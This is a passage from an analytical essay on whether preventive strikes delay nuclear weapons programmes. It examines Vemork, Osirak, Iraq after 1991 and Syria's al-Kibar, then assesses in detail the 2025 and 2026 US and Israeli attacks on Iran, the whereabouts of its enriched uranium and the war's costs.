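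Alex Bollfrass, who compared American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War, is more positive. He writes in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates, so the overestimate of Iraq's programme in 2003 was unusual. These figures are evidence that intelligence agencies do not routinely invent nuclear programmes. They are a weaker guide to whether to attack, because the overall success rate includes many easy cases, and a government considers attacking only a few of the states it watches. The frequency of underestimates also does not make any particular alarm more reliable.

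### Too early or too late

In a programme's first years, an attacker may see little beyond some purchases and a few scientists who have stopped publishing. The evidence improves as the state builds reactors or enrichment plants. But the state also gains time to bury them, spread them out and make fissile material it can hide elsewhere, and it may finish the weapon before the evidence is conclusive.

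The figures here are illustrative, and the last column multiplies the two before it.

| When the attack comes | Chance that the programme is real | Chance of destroying it if it is real | Chance that the attack destroys a real programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Middle | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Late | 95% | 20% | 19% |

An attacker who waits from the early stage to the middle one is just as likely to succeed, and the chance of attacking an innocent country falls from 50 per cent to 20. Waiting longer reduces that chance further, but by then the attack will probably fail, so the attacker never has both good evidence and an easy target.

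Dimona followed this pattern closely. Washington did not know what was there until 1960. By the time its sources reported a working separation plant, in early 1967, Israel was a few months from assembling its first devices. Cohen and Burr think that if the United States had discovered the site a year or two earlier, pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project. Early knowledge would have been useful even without bombing, and pressure on suppliers is much easier to reverse than an air raid if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

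An attacker may not even know which stage a programme has reached. In 1997 American analysts thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough fissile material for a weapon, but they could not tell whether it had already started. It had not, but if it had started right after the Gulf War, six years earlier, it could have been nearly finished.

The timing problem does not explain the decision to invade Iraq in March 2003, because the United States' own estimate put Iraq at least four years from a bomb. Inspectors could have used that time. Bollfrass found that intelligence tended to be more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter, because nuclear work is harder to hide with inspectors in the country. An attack can cut off that source of information, as it did in Iran in June 2025.

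## What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved before 2025

The case for attacking first depends on how long an attack delays the rival's bomb. Before the strikes on Iran in June 2025, the evidence came from a handful of campaigns, most of them against Iraq. The attackers often destroyed the buildings they aimed at, but it is much less clear how often they stopped a country from getting a weapon it would otherwise have had.

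### Who attacks, and whom

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They included attacks during wars that had begun for other reasons. They tested which circumstances made states more likely to attack or seriously consider it.

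They found that a state was more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme if the two had fought before, if the rival was highly authoritarian, or if their foreign-policy interests differed sharply. A government that has already fought its rival can easily imagine facing the rival's bomb in the next war. Israel left Algeria's reactors alone even though Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two had never fought a major war. Every state attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also considered or built a bomb. Attackers tend to expect dictators to be reckless with nuclear weapons, a fear that the two researchers consider overblown.

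Fear of retaliation or international condemnation made no clear difference in the statistics, although leaders have given both as reasons for holding back. Indian officials dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because they expected international condemnation, and the United States decided against attacking Chinese and North Korean sites partly because of the military risks. The statistics and the leaders' accounts may both be right. The data count a plan abandoned at the last minute as serious consideration of an attack, so a fear that matters only at the final step could barely show up. Governments also make such plans in secret, and the list of known abandoned plans is probably longest for countries that have opened their archives.

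In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) argued from their results that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it, but both countries bombed Iran in 2025.

### Sixteen attacks

A second study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they had delayed the target's bomb. It found evidence that the peacetime attacks had caused modest delays. The wartime attacks achieved less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

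Only two of the 16 attacks took place in peacetime, the Israeli raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Two cases are very little evidence for a general rule, and scholars still argue about one of them. The comparison with wartime attacks is also uneven, because a state that attacks in peacetime can pick a target it knows well, while an air force at war may bomb nuclear sites along with many other targets. Iraq's raids on the Bushehr power station, which West German engineers were helping Iran to build, were part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry, so they provide little evidence of how well bombing works against a weapons programme.

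Other researchers count differently. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, says arguably only three attacks were aimed specifically at nuclear facilities: those on Norway, Iraq in 1981 and Syria. Horschig (2024), in *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, counts 70 attacks since 1942 because she includes sabotage, cyberattacks and killings of scientists, the most common type on her list. A success rate for "attacks on nuclear programmes" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which list it comes from.

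### The heavy-water plant in Norway

German physicists wanted heavy water to slow the neutrons in their experimental reactors, and their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. British commandos tried and failed to destroy the plant in 1942. Norwegian resistance fighters then sabotaged it with Allied help, and in November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it.

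Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear facilities as targets of attack* says the bombing destroyed the heavy-water plant, but Fuhrmann says it set production back by only a few months. Fuhrmann's account fits better with what happened in 1944, when the Germans still had enough heavy water and equipment to be worth moving to safety, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across Lake Tinnsjø.

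The Allies needed about two years and several attempts to cut off Germany's supply of heavy water from a single plant. They could keep trying because they were already at war with Germany, so another raid could not start one. Germany never got a reactor to work, but its project was tiny compared with the American one and might have failed even with all the heavy water it wanted.

### What Israel hit at Osirak

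According to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005), Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and began considering nuclear weapons a couple of years later. It first asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused but agreed in 1975 to supply a research reactor. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

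Israel tried other methods before bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. Its diplomats pressed the suppliers, and in April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulon, damaging the reactor cores before France could ship them. Iranian jets attacked the reactor site in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran, but did only minor damage. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in under two minutes and returned without loss.

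Israel's June 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor did not destroy the reactor's fuel. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 per cent, in 1980. Two IAEA inspectors found the radioactive material at the site intact in an underground cellar, according to a British telegram sent from Baghdad in December 1981 (Nonproarchive, *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179*, 2023).

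Supporters of the raid on Iraq's reactor say it achieved a great deal. The Israeli government said at the time that the reactor could have produced bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima (*Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library). In 2002, former prime minister Ehud Barak said the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making that war easier.

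### Whether the reactor could have made a bomb

To make plutonium, the Iraqis would have had to put extra uranium in the reactor core, and preferably a blanket of uranium around it, and then extract the plutonium that formed. Estimates of how much they could have made differ enormously. The figures below are from Reiter, and the last column assumes 5 kilograms per bomb, which is enough only for a very sophisticated design. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best.

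| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, with no blanket | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| CIA, with a blanket | 10 kg | 6 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical than any of these, estimating shortly after the raid that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead.

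All of these estimates assume that nobody would have stopped the Iraqis. French technicians worked at the reactor and filed reports every day, and their contract gave them access until 1989. IAEA inspectors were due to come every two to four weeks, and the agency would probably have installed cameras. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, or more than three times a day for a year. It would also have used much more fuel than normal research, so France, which supplied the fuel, would have noticed and could have stopped deliveries. The CIA's higher figure depends on the blanket, and the CIA strongly doubted that Iraq could build one without the French or the inspectors finding out.

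Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, was less confident. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for several months after the Iranian raid, claiming the site was unsafe. It could have moved material between visits, or used a wartime blackout to blind the cameras. Moving irradiated samples is also normal at a research reactor, so some of these movements would not have looked suspicious. Reiter replies that some French technicians had stayed on site during the 1980 interruption, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

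Reiter's argument is the stronger one. Israel had fooled visiting American scientists at Dimona, but it ran that reactor itself and had weeks to prepare for each visit. Iraq depended on foreigners to run its reactor and would have had to deceive them every day. It could have expelled them and used the reactor openly for weapons, but Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, says the reactor would soon have run out of fuel.

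France was also trying to switch Iraq to a new fuel enriched to only about 7 per cent, which is useless in a bomb. Iraq refused at first, and France sent the original fuel because the new fuel was not yet on the market. By the end of 1981 France was insisting on the new fuel for any replacement reactor. Some writers credit the raid for this, but François Mitterrand, who favoured tighter controls on nuclear exports, had become president the month before the raid. American documents declassified in 2021 also suggest that the European suppliers had already contained the danger, according to *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (The Independent, 2021).

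### The secret programme after 1981

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and learn how to deceive the inspectors. The inspectors could then confirm that Israel had destroyed the reactor, and their confirmation made Iraq look harmless.

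Reiter reports that Iraq's programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures probably exaggerate the change in Saddam's determination, because enriching uranium in home-made plants costs far more than running a reactor bought from France. But they show that he was willing to pay for the more expensive route. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to scatter and disguise their buildings, and how to design walls that would blow away in an air raid and leave the structure standing.

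Tamsett argues that the raid worked because it forced Iraq to change methods. Without its reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium and ran into supply and engineering problems that it had not solved by 1991. The Iraq Survey Group's final report partly supports him. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the report's finding that the loss of the reactor, and Iraq's failure to replace it, "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program".

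Iraq did make progress with enrichment, though. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and the equipment to make more, and it planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimates that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995.

Iraq also planned a secret reactor of its own, called Project 182. According to FAS, the project began in 1984 or 1985, after talks with France on rebuilding Osirak failed. The Iraqis intended to reuse pumps and heat exchangers from the bombed reactor, but the IAEA found that the project never got beyond theoretical studies.

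The failure of the talks with France may be the strongest evidence in the raid's favour. Kreps and Fuhrmann argue that an attack can make foreign suppliers less willing to help a programme, citing France as their example. However, France agreed in principle to help rebuild the reactor, and according to the telegram from Baghdad, the talks were slow in December 1981 because Iraq was unsure what it wanted. France eventually gave up a profitable contract, but Mitterrand might have become stricter with Iraq even without the raid.

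*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor had mixed effects. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route to a bomb, but it also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, that programme was close to being able to make a bomb. In her account, Iraq had meant to use the French-supplied reactor to gain experience it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor free of inspections.

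Reiter agrees with Braut-Hegghammer about the reactor's weaknesses but thinks Iraq already wanted a bomb before the raid. He writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one. That claim comes from the memoirs of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose reliability is in dispute. Saddam's son-in-law, who had defected, called Hamza a "professional liar". If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel attacked when Iraq was not yet trying to build a weapon and provoked it into starting, whereas if Reiter is right, the raid led Iraq to expand an existing weapons programme and make it secret.

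### Why nobody can settle the question

To measure the delay, we need to know what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked. The table sets out three possibilities.

| What Iraq does without the raid | Iraq's likely position by 1991 | What the raid did |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot cheat at Osirak and starts no secret programme | No bomb in prospect | Brought a bomb closer |
| Cannot cheat at Osirak and starts a secret programme a few years later | Behind where it actually was | Brought a bomb somewhat closer |
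| Makes plutonium at Osirak without being stopped | Enough plutonium for a bomb, but perhaps no working design | Delayed a bomb |

Claims of a very long delay depend on the last row. At the Iraqis' own estimate of 2 kilograms a year, a reactor that started in 1982 could have produced 5 kilograms by about mid-1984. Jafar expected enough enriched uranium in 1993 or 1994, so on these figures the raid delayed Iraq in getting the material for a bomb by about ten years. But in 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not worked out how to build the explosive lenses that squeeze the core, or the device that starts the chain reaction. Reiter concludes that Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid. His conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because a government that had plutonium would have had more reason to hurry its weapon designers.

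The possibility in the middle row is the hardest to rule out. Saddam had talked publicly of an Arab bomb in 1975, feared Israel's bomb, and was fighting a long war with Iran. Reiter accepts that good inspections at Osirak might have pushed him into secret work anyway, but thinks the raid made him start sooner. The evidence that it did is fairly good, since Saddam freed Jafar and gave him his orders within months, but it is much harder to show that he would never have started without the raid.

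The Gulf War also makes the Osirak raid look better than it was. Iraq had no bomb in 1991 partly because Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and a large coalition went to war against him. If he had waited four or five years to invade, he might have had nuclear weapons by then, and historians would probably now describe the raid as a disastrous mistake. Israel could not have known in 1981 that he would invade before he had a bomb.

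### Iraq from 1991 to 1998

During the Gulf War the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites, including the research centre at Tuwaitha where Osirak had stood. It had far more aircraft than Israel had used and complete control of the air. It badly damaged some sites, but most of the bombs were unguided and many missed. Other sites survived because American planners did not know where they were, or that they existed.

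UN inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War were surprised by the size of its nuclear programme, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. The programme had stayed hidden partly because outsiders thought Israel's 1981 raid had already dealt with the problem. Braut-Hegghammer counts this false sense of security among the drawbacks of such attacks.

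Saddam gave up the programme in 1991, and inspections and sanctions kept him from restarting it. The bombing contributed by helping to win the war, which gave the coalition the power to force inspectors on Iraq. The inspectors then had years to look for sites that the United States could not have destroyed in the weeks of bombing because it had not found them.

In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah plant to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors. The plant had made parts for enriching uranium and had survived the war largely intact. Fuhrmann writes that the strike significantly curtailed this line of enrichment. Saddam had already ended the nuclear programme, so the missiles destroyed equipment that Iraq might have used later but did not delay any active work.

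The stated aim of the American and British bombing of December 1998, known as Operation Desert Fox, was to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes. It seems to have hit only one site of any nuclear importance, a plant with machine tools suited to making centrifuges, and so did little damage to a nuclear programme that had already ended. UN inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return until November 2002, so for almost four years nobody could check that the programme had ended.

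### The Syrian reactor

In 2007 Israel learned that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with help from North Korea. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the American air force could destroy it easily, but he refused because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it started operating.

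Syria did not retaliate, and few governments condemned Israel. Syria bulldozed what was left of the building, apparently to stop the IAEA from learning more about it. Its secrecy also made it harder to complain about the attack, since it would have had to explain what Israel had bombed.

Of all the attacks, Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's reactor has the best claim to have worked. Syria had one main facility, relied on a foreign supplier and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. There is no sign that it responded as Iraq did after 1981. How close Syria was to a weapon is still unclear, because the reactor had never run and so had made no plutonium. Israel removed a danger that was probably years away and suffered very little harm in doing so.

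### What the successful raids had in common

Israel could do serious damage in both peacetime raids because the Iraqi and Syrian programmes each depended on one large building above ground. Neither reactor was running yet, so neither country had gained much plutonium or expertise that could survive the bombing. Both reactors had come from abroad, and neither country could easily build another. In 1991, by contrast, the Americans faced a programme that Iraqi engineers had largely built themselves and spread over many sites.

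Neither target was able to hit back. Iraq was at war with Iran and had no forces to spare. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona in revenge for Osirak and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help, but neither showed much interest. The risk of retaliation was much greater with North Korea. Gary Luck, an American general, warned that if the United States carried out a similar strike there, "they will be coming south", meaning that North Korea would invade South Korea.

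Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A country that has only begun may decide that starting again is too expensive, as Syria seems to have done. A country that is partway there could either give up or rebuild, because rebuilding costs more but the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. A country that has already mastered the production of fissile material can rebuild quickly, and may well decide to go straight for a weapon. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to support a much stronger claim.

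If she is right, the best time to attack is early, when the evidence is weakest. Kreps and Fuhrmann noticed that the attacks that delayed a programme came long before any threat was imminent, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

An early attack on an easy target is also hard to repeat, because other governments learn from it. Reiter writes that after 1981, Iraq, North Korea and Iran all tried to disperse and hide their nuclear facilities. In 2009 Iran disclosed Fordow, an enrichment plant it had been building in secret near Qom. Its main halls were deep inside a mountain.

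## The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Iran was a much harder target than Iraq had been in 1981 or Syria in 2007. It had declared 22 nuclear facilities, and its own engineers could build centrifuges. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 and attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that was still going on in early December.

### Iran's programme in June 2025

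Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and it is the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons to have stockpiled uranium enriched to that level. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the bombing began on 13 June 2025, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. The stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so Iran had enough for ten.

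Very little enrichment work remained, since by the standard formula, reaching 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to turn natural uranium into weapons-grade material. Enriching enough 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade for one bomb takes roughly 60 separative work units, the usual measure of enrichment. If an advanced Iranian centrifuge does about five units a year, 170 of them could do that work in around four weeks. Iran had installed some 20,000 centrifuges of all types, so an attacker could destroy 99 per cent of them and still leave enough to make the material for a bomb.

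There was less evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb. In March 2025 the American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. They also said Iranians had begun to talk more openly about nuclear weapons. Israel said it had newer intelligence that Iranian scientists were making progress on weapon components, and President Trump sided with Israel against his intelligence director.

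The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, because Iran had failed since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Western officials suspect that uranium traces from these sites are evidence of a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). In the report that led to the vote, the agency said it had no credible sign that such a programme still existed. The breach was serious but did not contradict the American view of what Iran was doing in 2025.

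### The strikes of June 2025

Israel bombed Natanz and Isfahan and killed senior commanders and more than a dozen nuclear scientists, but it had no bomb heavy enough to reach the halls at Fordow. On 22 June seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs, twelve on Fordow and two on Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The fighting stopped on 24 June. Iranian authorities counted just over 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

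The IAEA judges that the attacks affected seven facilities that held nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab. Three of the seven were the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The other four, all at Isfahan, included plants that convert uranium from one chemical form to another. Conversion matters because the uranium gas enriched in centrifuges must be turned into metal for a bomb.

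Within two weeks, officials had given very different accounts of how much the strikes had achieved.

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | 21 June, Washington time | The enrichment plants were "completely and totally obliterated" |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, with low confidence | Leaked on 24 June | A delay of a few months |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | 25 June | Key facilities destroyed, which would take years to rebuild |
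| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | A delay of many years |
| IAEA head Rafael Grossi | Late June | Iran could enrich some uranium again within months |
| Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell | 2 July | One to two years, probably closer to two |

These officials had different reasons to sound confident, and none of them had access to the bombed halls. They were also assessing different things. Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding large plants, while Grossi was talking about how soon Iran could run a few groups of centrifuges, which is all a government needs if it already has uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The strikes could have set back Iran's nuclear industry by years and its shortest route to a bomb by much less.

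### The eight months before the second attack

On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, after the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

Inspectors had nevertheless begun to return. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, they had visited every facility that had not been bombed, except a power station in the early stages of construction. Iran still kept them out of all the bombed sites. It told the agency that normal inspections were impossible while threats of attack continued, and that it could cooperate more if the threats ended. Grossi answered that a treaty obligation could not depend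 on whether the threats ended.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iranian officials said they were no longer enriching uranium because of the damage. In his State of the Union address in February 2026, Trump said that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme, which he had earlier said was obliterated. If the Pentagon's estimate that the programme had been delayed by nearly two years was right, more than a year of that delay remained.

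American and Iranian negotiators were also holding indirect talks, which Grossi attended in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and they had arranged technical discussions in Vienna for the week beginning 2 March. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. Israel had also attacked in June 2025, two days before a planned round of American-Iranian talks.

### The war that began in February 2026

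Stopping an Iranian bomb was only one of Trump's stated aims. The Reuters report *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) describes "a host of objectives" that also included destroying Iran's ballistic missiles. American officials spoke of changing Iran's government and of punishing it for killing thousands of protesters that winter. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him, and many other senior officials.

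Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states that host them. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack; Khamenei is among the dead |
| 8 April | A two-week ceasefire begins, with Pakistan as mediator |
| Mid-April | Talks in Islamabad fail, and the United States blockades Iranian ports |
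| 21 April | Trump extends the ceasefire indefinitely |
| 17 June | The two presidents sign a memorandum to end the war, allowing 60 days to agree on terms |
| Late June | The two sides exchange strikes, then renew the ceasefire |
| 8 July | The ceasefire collapses after attacks on commercial ships in the strait and strikes by both sides |
| 9 September | The IAEA's board reports Iran to the UN Security Council |

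The memorandum of 17 June dealt first with shipping. Shortly before the signing, Reuters' *Iran Peace Deal Looms, New Military Action Flares Near Hormuz Strait* (2026) reported that the draft would reopen the strait and lift the American blockade. The memorandum left the harder nuclear questions for 60 days of negotiation, but the ceasefire lasted only three weeks of that period. A further truce in August also led to no settlement. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counts two major diplomatic efforts since February, both producing only pauses.

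ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the two sides were still exchanging strikes by late November, though much less intensely than in March. On 4 December Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Trump argued that the blockade was working so well that he needed neither a deal nor more bombing. He also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

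The second round of bombing seems to have added fairly little to the damage at nuclear sites, and most of the new war's targets were not nuclear. The IAEA used satellite pictures to identify damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water factory at Khondab. It also saw a damaged structure about 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr. A direct hit on that reactor could have released a great deal of radioactive material. Satellite pictures show little of underground halls, so the true damage may be greater.

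### What happened to the 60 per cent uranium

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where the uranium is. Much of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan before the 2025 strikes. In February 2026, Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the stockpile had survived. In August, Jakes (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands* that Iran appeared to have kept enough uranium for as many as ten bombs.

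That belief is based on what inspectors counted before the attacks and on the bombing, which seems to have barely reached the tunnels. It could be wrong. Some of the containers may have burst or be under rubble that would take months to clear, and Iran may have moved some of them. Early in 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles regularly coming and going near the tunnel entrance, and on 6 February it asked to check what was inside. Iran replied that the tunnels had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and did not let the inspectors in.

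The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to notice within a month if a bomb's worth goes missing. By December 2026 it had not seen Iran's stock for almost 18 months.

| | Before the June 2025 strikes | Late February 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enrichment plants** | Three known plants and a fourth that Iran had just declared | Three destroyed or badly damaged; the fourth not inspected | The same, with more damage at Natanz |
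| **Uranium at 60 per cent** | 440.9 kg, nearly all verified | Mostly intact, in the view of the IAEA and Western governments | No verification |
| **Inspectors** | Visited declared plants, but not centrifuge workshops | Had visited almost all the undamaged facilities, but none of the bombed ones | Had visited no declared facility since early June |

Safeguards in Iran were already incomplete before the attacks. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the IAEA's access to the workshops where centrifuges were made and assembled. The IAEA therefore could not have ruled out a hidden store of centrifuges even before the strikes. The attacks added uncertainty about the uranium, which inspectors had been measuring closely.

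### Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it had a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported on 13 November that diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. The agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

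The Isfahan plant could be an empty hall that Iran announced to make a point. But if it has even a couple of hundred working centrifuges near the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, Iran could have everything it needs to make weapons-grade material. Iran says the plant was also attacked but has offered no proof.

The other worrying site is Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. Iran began tunnelling there in about 2020, after sabotage wrecked a centrifuge workshop, and said it would move that work underground. Outside analysts think the halls may be deeper than Fordow's. The site is not among the 22 nuclear facilities Iran has declared. In September 2026, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported new alarm about the site and said that Trump had repeatedly threatened to bomb it. After the strikes on Fordow, digging deeper is an obvious response for a government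 that wants to keep enriching uranium, whether or not it intends to make a bomb.

### Who ended the inspections

Iran's government blames the American and Israeli attacks for inspectors' loss of access. After the vote of 9 September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman said the attacks had caused what others called non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks can't explain the original finding, which the board made before the first attack. They better explain what happened later, because inspectors were visiting Natanz and Fordow until the bombing started.

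Iran's ambassador to the IAEA also said that giving inspectors safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The American, British, French and German governments disagree, and in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) they cite the agency's view that no technical or safety reason keeps inspectors out. Whether inspectors can enter safely probably varies from site to site, but physical danger cannot explain why Iran will not tell the agency where the Isfahan plant is.

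A simpler explanation is that the uncertainty is useful to Iran. Revealing where the uranium is would give Israel and the United States a list of targets, and Iran would lose something it could trade. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 24 September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

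Diplomatic pressure has not changed this. A week after the June memorandum, Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026) reported that Grossi was confident the inspections would take place, but none had by mid-November. The board's September vote was 23 to 3, with Russia and China against, and either country can veto any action by the Security Council.

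### Whether Iran now wants a bomb more

The attacks gave Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want nuclear weapons. Two nuclear-armed states bombed their country twice in nine months and killed their supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, while North Korea, which has the bomb, has not suffered a similar attack. The attacks also removed the person who had restrained Iran's weapons programme. Khamenei had publicly forbidden nuclear weapons on religious grounds. Outsiders doubted how firm that ruling was, but American intelligence thought he had kept the programme suspended since 2003.

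A stronger reason to build a bomb does not prove that Iran has decided to build one. Iran has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the ceasefire terms it proposed in April included a promise not to seek nuclear weapons, though it could make that promise without giving anything up. There is no public evidence that Mojtaba Khamenei has ordered a weapon, but such an order would be secret, and his government might well wait until the bombing had stopped for good before carrying it out.

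The war has not made Iran more willing to give way. In July, officials described an American intelligence assessment that the strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported that by September, newer assessments suggested Tehran thought it understood its own military strengths and the limits of American pressure better than before. Its leaders had found that they could hurt their enemies without a bomb by closing the strait. This could reduce their need for a bomb, or make them more confident that they could survive the attempt to build one.

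### What the war has cost

By November 2026 the Pentagon put American military spending on the war at $48.3 billion, more than twenty times what Bilmes estimated the American strikes of June 2025 had cost. The Pentagon's figure excludes what Israel, Iran and the Gulf states have spent or lost, and the long-term cost of caring for wounded soldiers.

Thousands of soldiers and civilians have been killed or wounded. At the UN General Assembly in September, Pezeshkian held up a photograph of students at a school attacked during American missile strikes. The fighting also spread. Iran attacked Gulf states, which struck back. Israel occupied southern Lebanon after fighting resumed with Hezbollah. Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen launched an offensive in September and attacked Saudi airports in October.

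The closing of the strait caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. Fuel prices rose around the world, along with inflation and borrowing costs, so people in countries that took no part in the war have paid for it too. Some ships still get through. CBS News reports that American forces say they have guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude oil, but that much oil used to pass through the strait in about 100 days. In early December tankers were still being attacked, and American forces had destroyed two mine-laying drones within a week.

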